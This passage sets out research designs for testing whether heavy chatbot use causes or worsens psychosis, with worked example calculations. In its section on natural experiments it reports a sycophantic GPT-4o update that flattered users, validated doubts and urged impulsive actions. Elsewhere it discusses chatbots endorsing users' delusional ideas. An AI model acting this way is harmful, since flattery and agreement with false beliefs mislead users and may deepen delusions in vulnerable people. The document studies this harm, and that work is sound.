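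Even the share of users with real symptoms is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its software must accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. Suppose that 300 users in a million (0.03%) have such symptoms, and that the software detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 240 + 500 = 740 people, or 0.074%, and two-thirds of them would be false alarms. But it would also miss anyone who kept their beliefs out of the conversation.

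Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is the share of mental health patients whose notes over more than three years link a worsening psychosis to a chatbot. OpenAI's figures are the share of ChatGPT users, or of messages, with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but any similarity is a coincidence because the figures measure different things.

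### Why these counts do not give a risk ratio

To calculate a risk ratio for heavy chatbot use, a researcher needs four numbers:

| | New or worsening delusions | No new or worsening delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot use | a | b |
| Light or no use | c | d |

The hospital studies and the 185 reports count an unknown fraction of the heavy users who developed escalating false beliefs (a). None of them counts the heavy users who stayed well (b) or includes a comparison group of people who used chatbots little or not at all (c and d). OpenAI's estimate covers only ChatGPT users and does not separate heavy users from light ones. All these figures are compatible with a risk ratio of either 1 or 5.

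The case selection is also a problem, because the Vanderbilt researchers counted a patient as having AI psychosis only if raters judged afterwards that the chatbot had made the illness worse. The category therefore assumes that the chatbot contributed, as does Augustin and colleagues' definition of AI-associated delusions. The raters agreed on 86% of their first classifications, but they were reading the same notes, so if a clinician had wrongly blamed a chatbot, both raters could have repeated the mistake.

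### Case-control studies

A case-control study starts with people who have the outcome (cases) and similar people who do not (controls), then compares their earlier exposure. The cases should be everyone who comes to a chosen set of clinics with a new psychosis, whether or not anyone suspects a chatbot contributed. Controls should be drawn from people who would have gone to those clinics if they had fallen ill.

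Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with a first episode of psychosis and pair each with someone of similar age from the same area who doesn't have psychosis. For each pair, they check how much both people used chatbots during the same three months, ending before the patient became ill.

| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 40 | 20 |
| Light or no use | 160 | 180 |

odds ratio = (40 × 180) / (160 × 20) = 2.25

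Because a first episode of psychosis is rare, the odds ratio would be close to the risk ratio. A study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. If one person in 1,000 developed psychosis each year, a cohort study would have to follow 200,000 people for a year to find as many cases.

The controls show how much chatbot use to expect in people without psychosis, which the hospital studies do not show. Vanderbilt's patients with neutral chatbot use cannot provide this baseline, because they were also psychotic and the researchers found them through mentions of AI in their notes.

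Memory is a weak point of the design because a patient who has read about AI psychosis may search their past for chatbot use more thoroughly than a healthy control would. Account logs would therefore be better than interviews. People with a new depression might be as distressed and sleepless as the cases, which would make them fairer controls. But if chatbots also worsen depression, using these controls would hide some of the harm. Predisposition remains a problem with any controls, since people prone to psychosis may have used chatbots more for years.

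### Case-crossover studies

A case-crossover study controls for lasting predisposition by comparing each patient's chatbot use just before the illness began with their use in an earlier period. A family history of schizophrenia or a suspicious temperament is present in both periods, so it cannot by itself explain a difference in use between them.

Suppose researchers have logs from 200 patients and compare the four weeks before onset with four weeks half a year earlier.

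| | Light use earlier | Heavy use earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use just before onset | 45 | 30 |
| Light use just before onset | 110 | 15 |

Only the 60 patients whose use changed affect the result:

odds ratio = 45 / 15 = 3

The design does not control for the prodrome, because these early symptoms arise over time within the same person. Suppose that 30 of the 45 patients who switched to heavy use did so because they were already sleepless and suspicious. Without those symptoms, they would have remained light users and the odds ratio would have been 15 / 15 = 1, so early illness would account for the whole apparent effect of the chatbot.

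To tell whether heavy chatbot use came before psychosis, researchers must date the onset of the illness correctly. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who was already in treatment for psychosis when his parents noticed him spending most evenings with a chatbot. If researchers dated such an illness from a later hospital admission, the heavy use would seem to have come first. A lag window, which excludes chatbot use shortly before the recorded onset, would reduce this error but could miss harm that develops quickly.

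Chatbot use has also been growing in general, so many people will have used chatbots more last month than half a year ago, even if they are well. Researchers can measure this trend by making the same comparison in people without psychosis. If 24 of them changed from light to heavy use and 16 from heavy to light, their ratio would be 24 / 16 = 1.5. Dividing the patients' ratio of 3 by 1.5 gives 2, an estimate adjusted for the general trend.

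The design may work better for relapses than for first episodes. A clinic that already sees a patient every two weeks can record when suspicion or grandiosity begins to return, and the patient's chat logs can show whether heavy use started before or after. Early symptoms could still go unnoticed between appointments, but for days instead of months.

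## Natural experiments and a study that could settle the question

In case-control and case-crossover studies, people choose how much they use a chatbot, so an unnoticed early illness can still distort the result. A natural experiment can avoid this problem by using an outside event that changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their state, such as a company altering its chatbot overnight. If nothing else changed at the same time, researchers can treat the event much like random assignment.

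### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and by Friday everyone had it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's hidden instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

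With access to the logs, researchers could compare each user's messages before, during and after the days when the sycophantic version was running, so lasting predisposition could not explain a difference. If the feedback loop is real, users who already had an odd idea should have expressed more conviction during those days and less afterwards. If illness alone drives the beliefs, the change of version should have had no effect.

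The comparison is valid only if nothing else changed what people wrote. But news of the flattery may have led some users to test the chatbot with absurd ideas as a joke, which software could mistake for delusions. Researchers also couldn't simply compare people who used ChatGPT that weekend with people who didn't, since someone becoming manic is more likely to be up all night talking to it. The exposure was also too short to reveal much about beliefs that take weeks to develop.

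OpenAI may hold better evidence from before the launch. It had tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. The test measured whether people liked the new version, and they seemed to. If OpenAI still has those conversations, it could check whether users' own messages became more grandiose in one group than in the other.

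### The spread of chatbot memory

On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers got a memory that draws on all their past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, since updated). Free users began to get a lighter version on 3 June, so for almost eight weeks only subscribers had the new memory.

Researchers can analyse such a gap with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 subscribers wrote about a grandiose belief in the month before the change and 14 in 10,000 in the month after, while the figure for free users rose from 9 to 11. The estimated effect of memory is:

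(14 − 10) − (11 − 9) = 2 in 10,000

Subtracting the free users' rise removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as news coverage. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new memory both groups would have changed by the same amount. That assumption is doubtful here because the sycophantic update arrived two weeks into the gap. OpenAI has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, so the update may have affected subscribers more. A larger rise among subscribers could come from memory, the update or the two combined.

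OpenAI announced in *Dreaming* that a 2026 memory upgrade would reach subscribers in the United States first, then other countries and free users over the following weeks. Researchers could compare American subscribers with subscribers elsewhere, which would be a fairer comparison because both groups had chosen to pay.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the same kind of gap. Change.org gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before it gave the tool to Australians. Because people choose whether to use the tool, the study compared petitions by whether people had access to it, not by whether they used it. During the eleven weeks, AI wrote over half of the petitions by people with access. A study of chatbot memory should also compare people by access, since users can turn memory off. But a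 head start of a few weeks would reveal only effects that appear quickly.

Default settings also differed between countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that when free users got the new memory in 2025, it came on automatically for those who already had memory enabled, except in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, where users first saw a prompt. If many Europeans ignored the prompt, they provide a comparison group, although chatbot use could also have been growing at different rates in Europe and America.

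Difference-in-differences is weaker when people choose when their exposure changes. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users' posts in the year before and the year after they started using an AI companion, and matched these users with similar ones who had not started. This removes lasting differences between the groups, but someone who downloads a companion app just after a divorce would probably have written sadder posts that year anyway.

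### Model retirements

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed the model again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day.

The second removal therefore affected a small group who had deliberately kept an old model. Researchers could compare them with similar subscribers who had already switched. If GPT-4o's replies were sustaining false beliefs, the group that lost the model should have become less convinced of those beliefs after February. If not, the beliefs may no longer have depended on the chatbot, or the newer models may have supported them just as well.

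Removing a model can upset users as well as change the replies they get. People who considered GPT-4o a friend or partner may have grieved, slept badly or decided that the company was hiding something, and any of these could make a delusion worse. Users also had two weeks' notice, and anyone with some technical skill could keep using the model through OpenAI's interface for programmers.

*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) uses an interrupted time series to study Reddit posts from before and after disruptions to AI companions. This method extends the trend from before an event and measures how far later posts depart from it. The study can detect distress at losing a companion, but people who tell only their chatbot what they believe don't show up in public posts.

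### Outages and national bans

A ChatGPT outage cuts off everyone using it at that moment, and financial researchers have used outages to study investors. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages, and a placebo test showed no such effect. According to Singapore Management University, another study found that trading did not fall until about 30 minutes after outages began.

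Researchers could use chatbot outages to test part of the causal explanation, that chatbot use keeps people up at night, although a few hours without a chatbot are unlikely to end a delusion. If ChatGPT fails at 1 a.m., smartwatch data could show whether heavy users go to sleep earlier than usual. This method assumes that outages happen at random, but some may happen because unusually many people are online. Users can also switch to another chatbot during an outage.

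ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to it. Other European countries are the natural comparison group. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian software developers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week.

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) measured the share of Google searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's country, as 20.6 percentage points higher in Italy over the first working week. People who depended most on ChatGPT had the strongest reason to get around the ban, so a study of delusions might find no benefit from the ban because the people at risk never stopped using ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* limits this problem by covering only the first week, but a week is too short for a study of psychosis.

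The ban's effect would also have been too small to show up in hospital records. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, a meta-analysis by Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), estimates 26.6 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year. For Italy's 59 million people, that is about 1,200 cases in four weeks. If 1% of Italians were heavy users and heavy use doubled their risk, a perfectly effective ban would have prevented about 12 cases, while chance typically moves a count of 1,200 by about 35 in either direction.

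### Cases before and after GPT-4o

The Vanderbilt records also seem to contain a natural experiment. According to Psychiatric News, 24 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The records cover about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it, so the rate rose from about one case every four months to one a month. Such a large change is very unlikely to be due to chance.

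But more people were using chatbots by then. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026. Clinicians had also begun to hear about AI psychosis, which made them more likely to ask about chatbots and write down the answers. If three times as many patients used chatbots after the release, and clinicians were 1.5 times as likely to record a case, the number of recorded cases would rise 4.5-fold even if the risk to each user stayed the same.

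Many of the patients may not have been using GPT-4o. In the study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, "ChatGPT" was the matching search term for only 53.6% of the AI psychosis group. The withdrawn update also came almost a year after GPT-4o's release, so "after GPT-4o" covers several versions of the model.

The 17 patients with neutral chatbot use could serve as a check. If notes about recipes and homework also became four times as common after May 2024, growing use and growing attention would be enough to explain the rise in AI psychosis. But with so few patients, only a very large difference between the two groups would be informative.

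### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

The best-known natural experiment on social media used Facebook's staggered launch. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to everyone in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. They then used difference-in-differences to compare students at colleges that had just got Facebook with students at colleges that did not have it yet. ChatGPT had no such staggered launch, since it opened to the public in most countries at once.

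Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise from 25% to 27% in the share of students with depression. The effect was largest in students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics made them most prone to mental illness, and it grew with longer exposure. A chatbot that mainly harms predisposed people would produce the same pattern.

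The study assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed the same trend at colleges that got it early and colleges that got it late. But selective colleges got Facebook first, and their students may have been under growing pressure for other reasons. The researchers allowed for steady trends that differed between colleges. They also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which does not require different colleges to share a trend.

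Early Facebook was a different product from today's. The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that it had profiles and friends but no feed of content. Chatbots change even faster, so a careful estimate of how GPT-4o affected people in 2025 may be a poor guide to the effects of the models they use two years later.

### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also create the change themselves by paying people to stop using a service. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues did this with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, 2025). They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone took part in a study about giving up social media.

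Giving up Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for the many outcomes tested. The average effect was about as large as if 3.8% of people had moved from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

People moved most of the time they saved to other apps, and those who gave up Instagram moved all of it. A trial that pays people to give up ChatGPT could fail in the same way if they switch to Claude or Gemini, so it would have to cover all chatbots and check people's devices.

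Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if they had never run an experiment, first comparing heavy users with light users and then comparing people with themselves over time. Both approaches gave estimates that differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a serious concern for panel studies of chatbots, because even within-person comparisons can mislead.

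Smaller trials give different estimates of how much stopping helps. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 of them and found a small improvement in well-being (g = 0.17, where g is a version of Cohen's d for small samples). *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* combined 35 and found a similar improvement in depressive symptoms (g = 0.22, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.32). But according to PsyPost, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) found no significant effect on pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings or life satisfaction. Participants in all these trials knew whether they had given up social media, and people who expect to feel better often report that they do.

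### A cohort designed like a trial

It would be unethical to assign thousands of people to talk to a flattering chatbot for hours a day. Researchers can instead write down the trial they would run if they could, then copy each part of it as closely as possible with people who decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot. Epidemiologists call this target trial emulation.

| Part of the design | Imaginary trial | Cohort that copies it |
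|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Adults aged 18 to 35 who have never had psychosis or mania and use chatbots for less than 30 minutes a day | The same |
| Groups | At least two hours of chatbot use a day, or less than 30 minutes | The same, from account logs |
| Assignment | Random | People choose; researchers weight them by earlier risk, sleep, mood, drug use and beliefs |
| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The end of the month in which the logs place a person in a group |
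| Main outcome | A first episode of psychosis, or of mania with delusions | The same, judged by clinicians who have not seen the logs |
| Second outcome | Monthly change in conviction about each unusual belief | The same |

People who already use chatbots heavily can't join, because those who became ill early in their heavy use would be missing from the sample and the rest would look unusually resilient. Each month, researchers would check the logs of everyone still eligible, adding those who had moved to heavy use to the heavy group and those still below 30 minutes to the light group. The same person could be added to the light group in March and the heavy group in April.

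Setting the start of follow-up in advance prevents a common mistake. Suppose researchers defined heavy users as people who used a chatbot two hours a day for a year, and counted illnesses from the beginning of that year. A woman who used a chatbot heavily in February, then went into hospital in March and stopped using her phone, would not count as a heavy user. Leaving cases like hers out of the heavy-use group would make heavy use look safer than it is.

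At the start, researchers would record each participant's predisposition, sleep and symptoms of mania. If a participant belonged to a long-running study, they would add that person's answers from before ChatGPT existed. They would use the logs to measure the amount, timing and content of chatbot use. Every month, participants would rate how strongly they held each unusual belief they had mentioned, how much it preoccupied them and how much it distressed them. They would also answer questions about special powers and missions. Experts would check any discoveries participants claimed to have made.

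The researchers would repeat the analysis with lag windows of one, three and six months to allow for a prodrome, the period of early symptoms before an illness fully develops. They would also compare heavy users whose chatbots mostly endorsed far-fetched ideas with those whose chatbots mostly questioned them.

### How many people such a study needs

The main result would be a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which new cases appear among people who are still well, and the ratio divides the heavy users' hazard by the light users'. Suppose heavy use doubles the hazard and 10% of participants are heavy users. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), the number of new cases needed is:

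(1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.10 × 0.90 × (ln 2)²) ≈ 182

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The number of cases matters more than the number of participants, because people who stay well add little information about the ratio.

A study would need about 670,000 person-years, or 335,000 people followed for two years, to observe 182 first episodes of psychosis. This assumes about 27 first episodes per 100,000 person-years, which matches the rate of 26.6 in the meta-analysis by Jongsma and colleagues. Psychosis is more common in young adults than in the whole population, so a cohort aged 18 to 35 could be smaller, but it would still be very large.

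A study of people at clinical high risk would need far fewer participants. *Probability of Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk*, a meta-analysis by Salazar de Pablo, Radua and colleagues (2021), found that 19% develop psychosis within two years. At that rate, a study would need 182 / 0.19, or about 960 people. At the 16.2% rate in the cannabis study described earlier, it would need about 1,120. If a quarter of the participants dropped out before researchers could tell whether they had become ill, the study would have to recruit about 1,280 to 1,500 people.

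The smaller study could show whether heavy use brings on psychosis in people who already have early signs of it, but not whether heavy use harms people without such signs.

A study would also need fewer people if it measured conviction instead of illness. If 10% of participants were heavy users, researchers would need about 2,200 people, whom they could recruit from the general public, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between heavy and light users. However, a rise in average conviction is a much milder outcome than psychosis.

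A study just large enough to detect a doubled hazard could not rule out a 50% increase from heavy chatbot use, even if it found no difference. With 182 cases and an estimated hazard ratio of exactly 1, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.6. Narrowing that interval enough to exclude a 25% increase would take about 860 cases.

### Results that would count against each view

Researchers should publish these criteria before they see the data. Otherwise, each side could explain away an unwelcome result. The thresholds here are examples.

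| View | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Chatbot use strengthens false beliefs | The confidence interval excludes a hazard ratio above 1.25, and conviction rises no faster when chatbots endorse far-fetched ideas than when they question them |
| Early illness drives chatbot use | The hazard ratio stays near 2 with a six-month lag and in people with no symptoms at the start, and early symptoms do not predict heavier use later |
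| A third factor drives both | The hazard ratio barely changes after researchers account for sleep, drugs, mood and loneliness, and watching films late at night does not predict new delusions |
| Use and belief increase each other | Heavier use does not predict stronger belief a month later, or stronger belief does not predict heavier use |

One study could count against several views and still leave more than one plausible. For example, early symptoms might predict heavier use, while chatbot replies that endorse false beliefs might also strengthen them. In that case, the useful result would be the size of each effect.

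If the hazard ratio shrank with a longer lag, the result would be ambiguous, and the comparison between endorsing and questioning replies would matter more. However, users can steer a chatbot towards agreement, and someone with a firm delusion may try harder to do so, which could bias the comparison. Random assignment is the best way to remove that bias.

### What researchers may randomise

Ethics committees would be right to reject a trial that made a vulnerable person's chatbot more sycophantic. Researchers can instead randomise changes that are likely to help, so that nobody receives a chatbot riskier than the one they already use. For some heavy users, they could switch off the chatbot's memory, have it suggest a break after midnight, or pay the users to cut down. They could also give some people a version that questions far-fetched ideas while the others keep the standard version.

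Random assignment also reduces the number of people required. With two equal groups, a trial would need only about 66 new cases of psychosis to detect a treatment that halved the hazard. If 19% of the control group developed psychosis within two years, such a treatment would cut this to 10%, and the trial would need about 460 people. They would all have to be heavy chatbot users at clinical high risk, so many clinics would have to recruit together.

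Some people would ignore the instructions, as 15% to 20% of the deactivation group did on a typical day in Allcott and colleagues' trials. Researchers should compare everyone by assigned group, then estimate the effect of actually cutting down. Suppose a payment offer leads half of the participants to stop using chatbots, and average conviction in the whole group falls by 1 point. If nobody in the control group stopped and the offer worked only by getting people to stop, the effect on those who stopped was 1 / 0.5 = 2 points.

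A change meant to help users could also harm them. Some of the Danish patients used chatbots to ease loneliness, and taking that away could leave them worse off. A user whose chatbot begins to question a theory they care about might feel betrayed or switch to a chatbot that agrees more readily. Independent clinicians would need to review the monthly answers and contact anyone who was getting worse, although helping people early would also prevent some of the cases the trial was designed to count.

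Healthy adults can ethically take part in trials of mild sycophancy, such as the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. A longer version could keep the chatbot's memory on and have each person work on one idea throughout. Researchers would need to screen out people with early symptoms of psychosis and explain to participants at the end how the chatbot had flattered them.

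### Studies under way

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford have planned one of the first studies to connect chat logs with medical records. UCSF (2026) announced that the study would start later that year. The researchers intend to compare chat logs from patients with mental illness with the patients' psychiatric history and treatment.

Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist who also works on computational health, treats a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, not a cause. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Sarma says heavy chatbot use may likewise be a symptom, though he thinks it could also be a cause.

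Linked records could show whether heavy use began before or after a patient's first recorded symptoms, and whether the chatbot's replies changed before a relapse. But if the study includes only patients, it can't show whether heavy users are more likely to become ill. Sarma mainly hopes to find markers in the logs that identify a person in crisis, which companies could then use to restrict access or alert a child's parents.

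### The need for company data

Recruiting patients one at a time will not produce a study of the size calculated above. The Danish region with 1.4 million people would have about 380 first episodes a year at a rate of 27 per 100,000. If a tenth of the residents agreed to link their chatbot accounts to their medical records, researchers would need almost five years to collect 182 cases. This assumes that people who agree are at least as likely to become ill as those who refuse.

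Chatbot companies could test the effect of less agreeable replies much faster, because they already assign versions of their products at random. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a 10% drop, to 0.063%, would take about 2.1 million users in each group. The two groups together would make up less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's users. The classifier that detects these signs would have to use only the users' messages, because otherwise a chatbot that wrote more cautious replies could lower the count through those replies alone.

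A company can't see which of its users enter hospital, and outside researchers don't know which model a person used or which version an A/B test gave them. The two could work together as they did in the trials of Facebook and Instagram. Meta supplied internal data and some of its staff worked on the study, but the outside academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block any result. A chatbot study would need the same terms. It would also need users' consent to link their accounts to medical records, and a secure place where researchers could analyse conversations without taking copies away.
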